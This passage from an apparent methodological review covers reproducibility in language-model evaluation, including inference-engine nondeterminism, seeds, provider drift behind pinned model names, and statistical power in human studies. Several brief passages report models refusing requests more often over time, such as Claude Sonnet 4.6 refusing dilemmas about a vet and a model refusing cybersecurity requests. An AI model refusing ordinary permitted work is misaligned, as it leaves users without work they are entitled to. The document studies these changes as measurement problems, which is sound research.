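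A model's score can also depend on the software that runs it, which repeated runs on one system don't reveal. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 74.07% with one engine, LMDeploy, and 78.62% with two others. Repeated runs with the same engine agreed to within a few tenths of a point. A second model's scores differed by only 0.22 points across four engines, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

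Some apparent hardware effects are caused by changes in the prompt. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests before and after midnight, the change of date alone caused up to 37.6% of problems to get different texts on different GPUs. They fixed the date for their published results. In a three-week study, the prompt would change every day unless the researchers also fixed the date.

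### How far scores move between runs

When repeated runs produce different text, they often still reach the same answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, an open-source inference engine, and 33 of its 1,319 answers to GSM8K (2.5%) changed. The score changes by less than 2.5 percentage points if some answers go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

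Agents take many more steps, and their scores vary more. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on 500 coding tasks, each with two agent programs and two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all the tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. If every task had the same 30% chance of success, the standard deviation would be 2.0 points. The measured values are lower partly because an agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

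Half of the configurations used a temperature of 0, and their scores varied at least as much as those of the other half. At temperature 0, for instance, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks with one of the agent programs. Bjarnason and colleagues note that the standard deviation sometimes rose at temperature 0. But an estimate of it from ten runs can easily be off by a third, so the data don't establish an increase.

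The early divergence of these runs helps explain why temperature 0 had so little effect. It delayed the divergence, but almost every decision about which file to open or what to change still came after the texts had diverged. The tools then returned different output to each run, which made the runs diverge further.

Temperature 0 also lowered the scores of DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding. With the first agent program, it solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. With the other program, its average fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Devstral-2, another coding model, scored almost the same at both temperatures with the first program (63.5% and 63.8%). Researchers who choose temperature 0 for reproducibility may therefore greatly underestimate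 the performance of the system people use, and repeated runs would not correct the error.

More runs do reduce the noise. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference between two agents, the number of runs each agent needs is approximately

n = 15.7 σ² / Δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between agents takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These run counts give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so even 36 runs don't show that the better agent would also score higher on other tasks.

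Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, compared gpt-4o-mini, accessed through OpenAI's service, with Llama 3.1 8B, run locally on a single GPU. Nicholson sent each prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of different answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0, this ratio was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 for both.

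Nicholson misreads the hosted model's score of 0.24 as meaning that its output differed about a quarter of the time. A model whose output never varied would still score 0.03 to 0.05, and the score depends on the number of repeats. The Feynman experiment, with 80 distinct texts in 1,000 replies, would score 0.08 and look more stable than either model, although at least 92% of the pairs of replies differed. The comparison also can't show that hosting caused the difference, because the models were not the same.

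The local model's result is harder to explain. The model processed one request at a time with fixed seeds, so changes in batch size can't be the cause. Caching is a possible cause that Nicholson didn't test. Inference engines often store their calculations for a prompt and reuse them when the prompt is repeated. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the same model's scores with and without this reuse in vLLM, the engine Nicholson used. In vLLM's default mode, the scores matched exactly in only 3 of 14 comparisons. The first request, made without the cache, could therefore produce one text, and later requests that use the cache could produce another.

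None of these experiments includes human participants. Every repeat starts from the same text and nobody reacts to the replies, so the results describe only the assistant's part of the sampling component. Simulated users would add a second model's randomness, and people would also vary their wording. Nicholson varied the wording by hand, replacing words in the prompts with synonyms. At temperature 0, the share of different answers rose from 0.24 to 0.57 for the hosted model and from 0.09 to 0.27 for the local one. Many of those answers probably differed only in phrasing, since the measure counts any change in the text.

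### What a seed can guarantee

Even with a fixed seed, rounding can change which token a random draw selects. In the earlier example, where the boundary between "train" and "bus" was at 0.665, a draw of 0.6651 picks "bus". If a different batch size moves the boundary to 0.6652, the same draw picks "train".

Exact repetition therefore requires both repeatable draws and repeatable scores. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how SGLang makes the draws repeatable. The usual sampling function gives different results when the batch changes. SGLang's replacement uses the seed to compute a random number for each candidate token, adds it to the token's score and selects the token with the highest total. Other users' requests do not affect the random numbers. If these numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this method selects each token with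 exactly its softmax probability.

On a researcher's own hardware, a seed can guarantee the same text only under certain conditions. According to the documentation page *Reproducibility*, the vLLM engine does not guarantee repeatable results by default. For offline jobs, researchers can either make the order of processing deterministic or switch on batch invariance. A server that accepts live requests needs batch invariance. Both guarantees hold only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

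Researchers who want independent repeats can get identical runs if they use the default seed. vLLM's default seed is 0, so restarting the program ten times may produce the same run each time. SGLang's deterministic mode gives every request a seed of 42 by default, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. If both the assistant and the simulated user in the example ran this way, the 50 conversations for each task and assistant would be identical. Each repeat needs its own seed, which the researchers should record.

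Hosted services offer much weaker guarantees of repeatability. OpenAI calls its seed setting a "best effort" and says it does not guarantee determinism. Its replies include a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration. If the seed, settings and fingerprint match, the outputs should "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, warns that longer replies are generally less repeatable even with a seed.

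OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the company has marked it as deprecated in its older interface, Chat Completions, and that the newer one, Responses, has no such setting. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for the older interface, recommends Responses for new projects. The settings that Chat Completions accepts also vary between models.

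### Deterministic modes and their cost

Both open engines now have a mode that makes scores independent of the batch. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. The feature runs on recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the developers list the models they have verified it on, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's open models. SGLang's mode works with several attention kernels. In LMSYS's tests of the first release, 50 trials of one prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and only one in the deterministic mode.

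Independent tests by Qin and colleagues found gaps in these modes. They ran two versions of each engine's mode, with different attention kernels, and checked whether the scores matched to the last bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, both vLLM versions and one SGLang version passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of verified models, all four versions failed some comparisons of every kind. When the batches differed, vLLM's scores matched in 193 of 296 cases with one kernel and 242 with the other. Mismatched scores need not change the text, and Qin and colleagues see these results as limits on what the modes cover, not necessarily as bugs.

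One of the failures can affect conversations that researchers store and later resume. An engine processes a prompt in large blocks but generates its reply one token at a time, and the two processes can use different kernels. On Llama 3.1 8B, the remaining SGLang version gave the same scores for both in only 3 of 384 comparisons. When researchers reload a conversation, the engine processes its earlier replies in blocks, although it originally generated them one token at a time. The next reply can therefore differ from the original even though the stored text, the model and the seed are the same.

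Using a different number of GPUs can also change the output. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that batch-invariant kernels alone don't prevent this, because the order in which the GPUs combine their partial sums depends on how many GPUs there are.

Estimates of the overhead vary with the model and the load, and newer methods have reduced it considerably. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because engines choose different kernels for different batches. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice in advance. *BlockLock* (2026) and *CoRun* (2026) keep the ordinary kernels but give every batch the same shape. CoRun does this by padding batches that aren't full, which works because most kernels process all positions in a batch the same way.

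| Method | Cost relative to the standard mode | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, first deterministic release (LMSYS) | 34% more time on average | 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU |
| SGLang, deterministic mode in 2026 (Xin and colleagues) | 1.59 to 6.34 times the time per token | Two larger models, four GPUs |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode (Xin and colleagues) | 2.83 to 10.3 times | The same |
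| Detent (Xin and colleagues) | 1.04 to 1.17 times | The same |
| Fixed batch shape (*BlockLock*) | 5.4% to 6.9% more time | 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, batches of four |

Whether even a small slowdown is worthwhile depends on what the researchers want to repeat. Suppose a deterministic mode doubles the running time. The example's 1,200 simulated conversations would then take as long as 2,400 ordinary ones. Running the extra 1,200 instead would halve the sampling variance, which the deterministic mode leaves unchanged. But the deterministic mode would let the researchers regenerate any conversation exactly, for example to check that their archived code and settings produced the results. If they only need to analyse the same words again, they can store the transcripts.

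Determinism is of limited help in experiments that change one thing and replay the rest. Li and colleagues replaced single replies in failed conversations, but some of those conversations would have succeeded on a second attempt without the edit. In a deterministic mode, the unedited conversation would fail on every replay, so any success after an edit would seem to be caused by the edit. But the edit also acts as a new random draw, because it changes the text from which the model computes every later token. To separate the effect of the edit's content from that of the new draw, researchers still have to run both the edited and the unedited conversation with many seeds.

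## Repeated tests of commercial models over months: changes behind the same name

The experiments on sampling and rounding kept the model fixed. Users of a commercial service can't, so the same prompt sent in January and in June may reach two different systems.

### Version drift and product drift

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, separates two kinds of change. In version drift, the provider serves the same model differently, for example by changing the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind a name, redirects requests to another model, or shuts the model down.

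An alias is a general model name that the provider switches to newer models from time to time. A pinned identifier, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, usually contains a date and should return the same model every time. Pinning avoids the changes caused by a moving alias, but it does not prevent version drift. According to the provider documents that Facchini collected, OpenAI changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can change the output of an unchanged model. Anthropic redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

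### The 2023 comparison of GPT-4 with itself

In the best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in mathematics, coding and answers to sensitive questions. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the tests showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour but not a loss of ability. One test asked whether numbers were prime, and all of them were. GPT-4 answered yes to nearly all of them in March and no to nearly all in June, so its score fell sharply, even though it might have been equally bad at telling primes from other numbers on both dates. In the coding test, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test failed any program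 that didn't run exactly as printed, even if the code itself was correct.

Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the fall to the June version less often following the instruction to reason step by step. Format therefore largely explains the coding result, but the model did get worse at the prime test with that prompt. This distinction is important for claims about what the model can do, but it hardly matters for repeating a study, because the same procedure gave a different result in both cases.

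The 2023 study also reported a baseline that many later ones lack: how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again. This rate was 2.8% in one case and 7.0% in the other, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Nobody can rerun the full comparison because neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available, as Michaelov and colleagues point out.

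### One pinned model, tested a year apart

Facchini designed an artificial investment decision. The model reads a short pitch for a start-up and a line about its founder, then answers whether it would invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university vary. Combining 36 names (three female and three male for each of six origins) with six universities (one elite and one less prestigious in each of three countries) gives 216 profiles. One run presents each profile 25 times, which takes 5,400 calls.

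| Date | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

The total is 248,400 calls. By the second wave, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was the only one of the four original models still available under its old name. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. The prompt files from the two Septembers were byte-for-byte identical, so they cannot explain any difference in GPT-4.1's answers.

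The analysis tracked nine effects of the founder's profile on the amount invested. The table shows five of them as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Effect for GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
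| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects showed that they had changed over the year (p = 0.005). The test statistic was 3.29, whereas an unchanged model would typically give a value near 1. Facchini detected no change in any effect between September and October 2026.

### Why no single effect survived correction

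The 900 calls with French founders use only six names. If the model's response to "Jean Martin" changed for some reason specific to that name, all 150 calls using it would be affected. Facchini therefore clustered the analysis by name, which in effect compares six French names with six White American ones. When every call counts as a separate observation, several of the one-year changes look clear, and the one for French names has a p-value below 0.001. With clustering, that p-value rises to 0.015.

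The p-value rises again because the most striking of nine effects will often look unusual by chance. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest of the nine p-values by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. The corrected p-value is 0.13 for French names and higher for every other effect. The joint test needs no such correction because it treats the nine changes as one hypothesis, so several moderate shifts can add up to clear evidence.

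Whether to cluster depends on the question, as does the choice between treating tasks as fixed or random. A claim about how GPT-4.1 treats French founders in general must allow for other French names. But a shift on these 36 names is enough to show that something behind the identifier changed, so the call-by-call analysis is the relevant one for that question. It gives stronger evidence of drift than the clustered tests do, as long as calls made on the same day are independent.

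The five-week comparison is a weaker control than it first appears. Facchini tested its nine effects one at a time, and the one-year comparison also shows no change when tested that way. The two comparisons differ mainly in the size of the changes. The elite effect moved by 0.10 in a year and 0.01 in five weeks, and the French effect by 0.30 and 0.07. With only one repeat, it is hard to know how much these estimates normally vary from week to week. The clustered analysis would also miss most changes in the elite effect smaller than about 0.18. Joint tests of this kind can reject the null hypothesis too often when there are few clusters, so the p-value of 0.005 may be somewhat too low.

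### Why the outputs cannot reveal the cause

The researcher would see different answers under the same name whether the cause was a new filter, a different server configuration or a substituted model. In 2025, Facchini's program didn't store the model name that the service returned with each reply, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. OpenAI's documents describe a way the output could have changed, but none of them places such a change within these twelve months. Facchini therefore claims only that the identifier returned something different, and offers version drift as an interpretation.

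All 16 runs with the original pitch, across five providers, favoured founders from elite universities, but the preference took different forms in the successors of the original models. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, however, the gap in the amount shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought the bias had fallen sharply.

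A standardized measure can mislead in such comparisons. The elite effect rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations between Mistral's earlier model and its successor, although the gap in euros fell from about €24,100 to €19,700. The new model's amounts varied much less, so the smaller gap equaled more standard deviations.

### Notice periods and silent redirection

Facchini also coded 43 passages from the documentation and contracts of six companies, as they stood on 29 October 2026.

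| Company | Notice stated for standard models | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Google | None | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice stated in their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay stable, and all let the provider change or discontinue the service. Large customers may have different contracts. One person did the coding, with help from a language model. OpenAI plans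 to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, after which nobody outside the company will be able to extend the one-year comparison.

Models can also change or become unavailable without being retired. On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its changelog, but according to Facchini nothing in the replies indicated it. A team that collected data throughout October and never read the changelog would have pooled two models under one name. The elite effect was 0.41 for the older model in September and 0.61 for the newer one in October. Anthropic's Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, long enough to stop most of a three-week study.

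### Settings that researchers cannot control

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, accepts no temperature setting. Facchini used a temperature of 0.7 for the models that allowed it, but for Claude could choose only the level of reasoning effort. On Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, users cannot turn off the reasoning that precedes an answer. Researchers therefore cannot always report these settings, match them across models, or set the temperature to 0.

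Even a setting that the service accepts may have little effect. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) sent 1.35 million questions about moral dilemmas to ten models. With reasoning set to low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of calls and GPT-5.6 Luna used none on 60.5%. In one configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens and used a median of seven. If a provider changed how much a model reasons at a given setting, researchers could not detect the change from the requested setting alone, so they also need to record how many reasoning tokens the model used.

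### Other reports of drift in 2026

Some reports of drift have simpler explanations. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o as a judge for an agent that learns which of eleven answering strategies to prefer, with each verdict raising or lowering a strategy's weight. Liu measured how far preferences learned on text tasks carry over to visual tasks. This measure averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, with the same pinned identifier. Liu calls a silent update the only plausible explanation.

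The batches undoubtedly differ, but a silent update is not a convincing explanation. The agent picks strategies at random and every verdict changes a weight, so even a judge with no preference should leave small differences between runs. The sixteen exact zeros (eight in each direction) more likely mean that verdicts never reached the weights, perhaps because of errors or an answer format that the program couldn't read. The calls also went through a proxy, a third party that forwards requests to OpenAI. When Liu repeated the experiment through a different service on 27 June, the effect returned at about its May strength, so a silent update would have had to be reversed or to have affected only one route.

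The access route also affected Gemini 3 Flash's moral ratings. Huang found a correlation of only 0.70 between ratings obtained through a command-line program and those obtained through Google's interface for bulk requests, because the program added its own text to the prompt.

Huang also reports that, between two rounds of data collection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to refuse two dilemmas about a vet. With reasoning off or at low effort, it refused 471 to 479 of 480 rating questions about them. With the reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, it refused none, even though it hardly used the budget. A simple change in the model's willingness to answer would not explain this pattern, which suggests that the provider handled the two types of request differently. The case is also weaker evidence than a change behind a dated identifier would be, because the name claude-sonnet-4-6 contains no date.

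In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) tracked four GPT models for 18 months on predicting the band gap, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity. The largest deviation from a model's average error ranged from 9% for GPT-4 to 43% for GPT-4o. They attribute the 43% to a change on 20 November 2024. Michaelov and colleagues list a GPT-4o version with that date, so an alias had probably moved to a new model. The smaller deviations are hard to interpret because error varies between tests even when a model never changes, and Venugopal and colleagues do not compare them with same-day repeats.

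The largest shifts occur between versions with different names. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review submissions to a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers as worth accepting, while Opus 5.5 rated only 10% of them as worth accepting. Between two versions of Gemini, the share fell from 68% to 15% on 60 papers. No paper went from reject to accept in either comparison. When the same version reviewed a set of about two dozen papers again, between one and five verdicts changed. The version changes were visible in the models' names, but they show how much a redirected alias could alter the results of a study that uses a language model as its grader.

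The order of the papers was more stable than the verdicts. The two Opus versions' rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73. If each version accepts the top 30% of its own ranking, they agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 if they use their raw ratings. Researchers who must change graders can therefore keep their results partly comparable by using ranks, but regrading the old material with the new grader is better if they still have it.

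### Testing for drift against same-day repeats

To detect drift, researchers can send a fixed set of prompts at intervals and compare the answers. Any two batches of answers will differ, so the comparison needs a null distribution, the range of differences that an unchanged model would produce.

Suppose the researchers in the example study send 100 anchor prompts to assistant A five times each in the first week and again in the third, and score every answer as pass or fail. The prompts are the same both times, so their difficulty cancels and only sampling noise remains. If p is a prompt's chance of success and p(1 − p) averages 0.16 over the prompts, the typical difference between two batches is

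√(2 × 0.16 / 500) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

About 95% of differences would be smaller than 5 points, so a fall of 4 points would be unremarkable and a fall of 8 would be good evidence of a change. Twenty answers per prompt would halve the typical difference. Researchers can also build the null distribution from the data. They shuffle each prompt's ten answers, split them into two groups of five and recalculate the overall difference, repeating this several thousand times.

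Both calculations assume that answers to the same prompt vary independently. Running several batches on the same day tests this assumption. If those batches typically differ by 4 points instead of 2.5, something about the service varies within the day, and the threshold for drift has to be higher.

In Facchini's tests, Claude Fable 5.1's elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and the change remained significant after clustering and correction (p = 0.009). The share of answers naming exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. But in the October run, the first five repetitions took 48 minutes and the other twenty took 18, so server conditions may have changed partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite effect was 0.27 in the first half of one run and 0.42 in the second, although that could be chance. Because each model's test was repeated only once, Facchini cannot tell whether Claude really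 changed or normally varies this much. Baseline batches spread over several hours and days would have helped to answer this, and Facchini recommends that future studies alternate between models and dates.

Kaplan proposes a similar null test, in which two independent samples of the same model should show no difference. Kaplan also requires a study that finds no drift to state how large a change it could have missed. In the example, an observed fall of 1 point has a 95% interval from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 4, so the researchers can rule out a fall of 10 points but not one of 5.

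Anchor prompts should also cover several kinds of behaviour, each scored separately. In a preliminary experiment by Kaplan, an overall score across seven traits didn't change after fine-tuning on harmful advice, although two of the traits shifted clearly. Reasoning before answering can also hide a change. One fine-tuned model looked unaffected with reasoning on until harmful advice made up 90% of its training examples, but with reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as that share grew. Kaplan produced these changes deliberately in two small open models, so the method's performance on a provider's real updates is still unknown.

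Frequent checks cause false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% level would signal drift two or three times a year even if the model never changed. Testing a second batch immediately after an alarm rules out most of these. The grader should also be checked, because a change in the grader looks the same as a change in the assistant. Regrading the stored answers from the first week distinguishes the two, because those answers are fixed.

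### The case for open-weight models, and its limits

Researchers can avoid provider drift by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep unchanged. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use open-weight models whenever possible and to justify any exception. They accept closed models for showing that some system can do a task, or for producing solutions that people can check independently. They consider closed models adequate for measuring how a model behaves or comparing it with others only if the provider lets users select an exact version, keeps old versions available and gives credible assurances of both. They know of no provider that does all this.

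Their argument goes beyond changes over time. A commercial assistant may include a hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider places before the user's message), filters, web search and a memory of past conversations. A researcher who sees only the replies can't tell which of these parts produced a result. With open weights, the researcher can run the language model without these additions.

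Even with open weights, the hardware and inference engine can change the text a model produces, so researchers need to record both. Large models also require expensive machines, and Michaelov and colleagues suggest renting access from a hosting company. They maintain that this solves the problem of versions, but Facchini's experience suggests that it does not. Together AI withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, from the service used in that study. The company's documentation promises only three days' notice before it redirects requests to another model. Open weights therefore protect a study only if the researchers can run them elsewhere.

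A more serious limit is that the open model may be the wrong system to study. If the question is whether people plan better with the assistants they use, results from a less capable open model without the product's search tools and filters can be repeatable without answering it. Michaelov and colleagues agree that research on how AI affects people should generally use deployed systems. They are less willing to accept high performance as a reason for choosing a closed model, because scores from a changing system are unreliable. That is too strict for studies of what people can achieve with the best available help, since the effect might not appear at all with a weaker model.

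The case for open weights is stronger for the other models in a mixed study. In the example, the simulated user and the grader don't need to be popular products, so the researchers can use open models for both and freeze them, if those models do the jobs well enough. They can also send the anchor prompts to an open-weight model on their own machine. If its scores stay the same while assistant A's scores fall, the prompts, the grader and the analysis code are unlikely to be the cause.

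## Trials with human participants: small samples and models that change during the study

Researchers can keep a simulated user or a grader unchanged by choosing an open-weight model, but they can't keep people unchanged. Most human studies are also small, and the assistant may change before the last participant finishes.

### How many people take part

*Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) counted the participants in every user study that appeared in 2014 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The most common sample size was 12, used in 57 of the 560 studies that reported one. Of these studies, 70% had fewer than 30 participants, and the median was 18, so the invented study's twenty participants are typical. The median was 15 for in-person studies and 77 for remote ones.

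Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, found a median of 40 participants in CHI papers from 2019 to 2023. They looked only at papers with statistical tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that studies have grown. They extracted the numbers with a language model, which got the number of participants wrong for 12 of the 64 tests they checked by hand. Studies of new language-model tools can still be very small. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) reports a median of 12 participants in studies of tools that let people work with charts through a language model.

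Human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance, tend to be larger. They usually give access to some participants at random and withhold it from the rest. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run such studies. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

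### What twenty people can detect

The invented study has a standard error of 0.086 when its tasks count as a sample of possible tasks. Its result is significant at the usual 5% level if the estimated difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is about 17 percentage points. If the true difference is also 17 points, random error puts the estimate below this threshold half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

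(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.086 ≈ 0.24

So the study can reliably detect only a difference of about 24 percentage points, such as 60% success with A and 84% with B. With only six pairs of tasks, even an unlimited number of participants would leave a standard error of 0.058, so the study would reach 80% power only for differences of 16 points or more.

Few researchers do this calculation in advance. Ortloff and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers used a power analysis. The required sample size also depends heavily on the assumed effect size. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), which tested a tool for viewing and steering a model's reasoning, chose 16 participants by assuming an effect of 0.8 standard deviations and described this as medium. By the usual convention, 0.8 is large and 0.5 is medium. If every participant uses both systems, a sample of 16 gives about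 85% power to detect the large effect but only 46% for the medium one.

Caine seems to have made the opposite mistake, giving 0.49 as the power to detect a large effect when 17 people each try two conditions. That figure matches the power for a medium effect. For a large one, the power is about 0.87. Small CHI experiments of this kind are therefore more likely to detect large effects than Caine suggests, though they would still miss about half of the medium ones.

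*Bloom* (2025), a study of a language-model coach for changing habits, took a more informative approach. It had 54 participants and no power analysis in advance, but it reported the smallest effect it could detect with 80% power, which was 0.78 standard deviations for a comparison between its two groups. Detecting an effect of 0.3, which is common for health apps, would have required at least 352 people.

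### Why significant results from small studies are too large

If researchers publish only significant results, readers of the invented study will never see a difference smaller than 17 points, however small the true one is. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, derive how far the average significant result overstates the truth. Let θ be the true difference divided by the standard error, and c the threshold of 1.96. The average overstatement, in standard errors, is

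[φ(c − θ) + φ(c + θ) − 2θ(1 − Φ(c + θ))] / [2 − Φ(c − θ) − Φ(c + θ)]

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The denominator is the study's power. The table applies the formula to a standard error of 0.086.

| True difference | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
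| 5 points | 9% | 21 points | 4.1 times |
| 10 points | 21% | 22 points | 2.2 times |
| 15 points | 41% | 23 points | 1.5 times |
| 24 points | 80% | 27 points | 1.1 times |

The significant estimates are similar whether the true difference is 5 points or 15, so readers can infer little from a published estimate of 22 points about which is true. The confidence intervals are also unreliable. If the true difference is 5 points, only 66% of the significant studies have a 95% interval that contains it.

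Medical trials have the same problem. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates a median power of 13%, at which significant results overstate effects by a factor of 2.9 on average. At very low power, significant results can also have the wrong sign. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6% power, in which this happened in 24% of the significant results.

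van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinking the estimate towards zero. If true differences between assistants are centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ, the best guess is the estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + SE²). With τ = 0.10, an estimate of 22 points shrinks to about 13. The difficulty is choosing τ, since few fields have a large and unfiltered collection of earlier results from which to estimate it.

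Exaggerated estimates make failed replications likely even when the original researchers did nothing wrong. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimated how often a result with a p-value of 0.05 would be significant again, in the same direction, with the same number of participants. The probability was between 0.10 and 0.25 in experimental economics, psychology and experimental social science, compared with about 0.5 if the original estimates were exactly right. In experimental economics, a result needed a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance of repeating. Vu and Faridani attribute these figures to low power. Selective publication can't explain them, because they apply to results with a given p-value, whatever share of those results journals accept.

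### Why a null result says little

If assistants A and B are equally good, the invented study finds no significant difference 95% of the time. If B is 10 points better, it still finds none 79% of the time. A null result is therefore only 1.2 times as likely when the assistants are equally good as when B is 10 points better. Vu and Faridani obtain a similar asymmetry for experimental economics. When the original finding has a p-value of 0.05, a successful replication lowers the probability that the true effect is close to zero from 0.16 to 0.02, but a failed one raises it only to 0.21.

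The confidence interval is more informative than whether the result is statistically significant. An estimated difference of 3 points with an interval from −14 to 20 is compatible with B being much better. Researchers who want to show that two assistants are about equally good need to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter and collect enough data to rule out larger ones.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, asked 100 people to rank replies from variants of two language models. Some variants had extra training or prompts for understanding the user's state of mind. They conclude that the improvements are often too subtle for users to notice. But the participants were split between the two models, so a lack of clear preferences could also mean that too few people ranked each variant.

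### What people who run uplift studies report

Having more participants does not prevent several of the problems that interviewees described to Paskov and colleagues. The researchers rated how specific each of the nine problems is to language models, and gave the highest rating only to the possibility that the system under test changes during the trial. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, said the same model had started refusing many more requests since planning began.

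The comparison group also varies between studies and over time. Some studies allow it only web search, while others provide human experts or other software. As companies build AI into search engines and editors, a group without AI becomes less representative of how people normally work. The measured benefit of an assistant may therefore shrink from one year to the next because the control group has better tools, even if the assistant is as good as before.

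Participants also differ in how well they use AI, and they improve with practice. An interviewee from an AI company expected complete beginners to gain little at first but to do much better after six months of learning. If one group has more experienced users by chance, the comparison is skewed. Researchers can reduce this risk by measuring experience at recruitment and randomizing experienced and inexperienced people separately, so that the groups have the same mix. Training everyone beforehand narrows the differences in skill, but the results then describe trained users.

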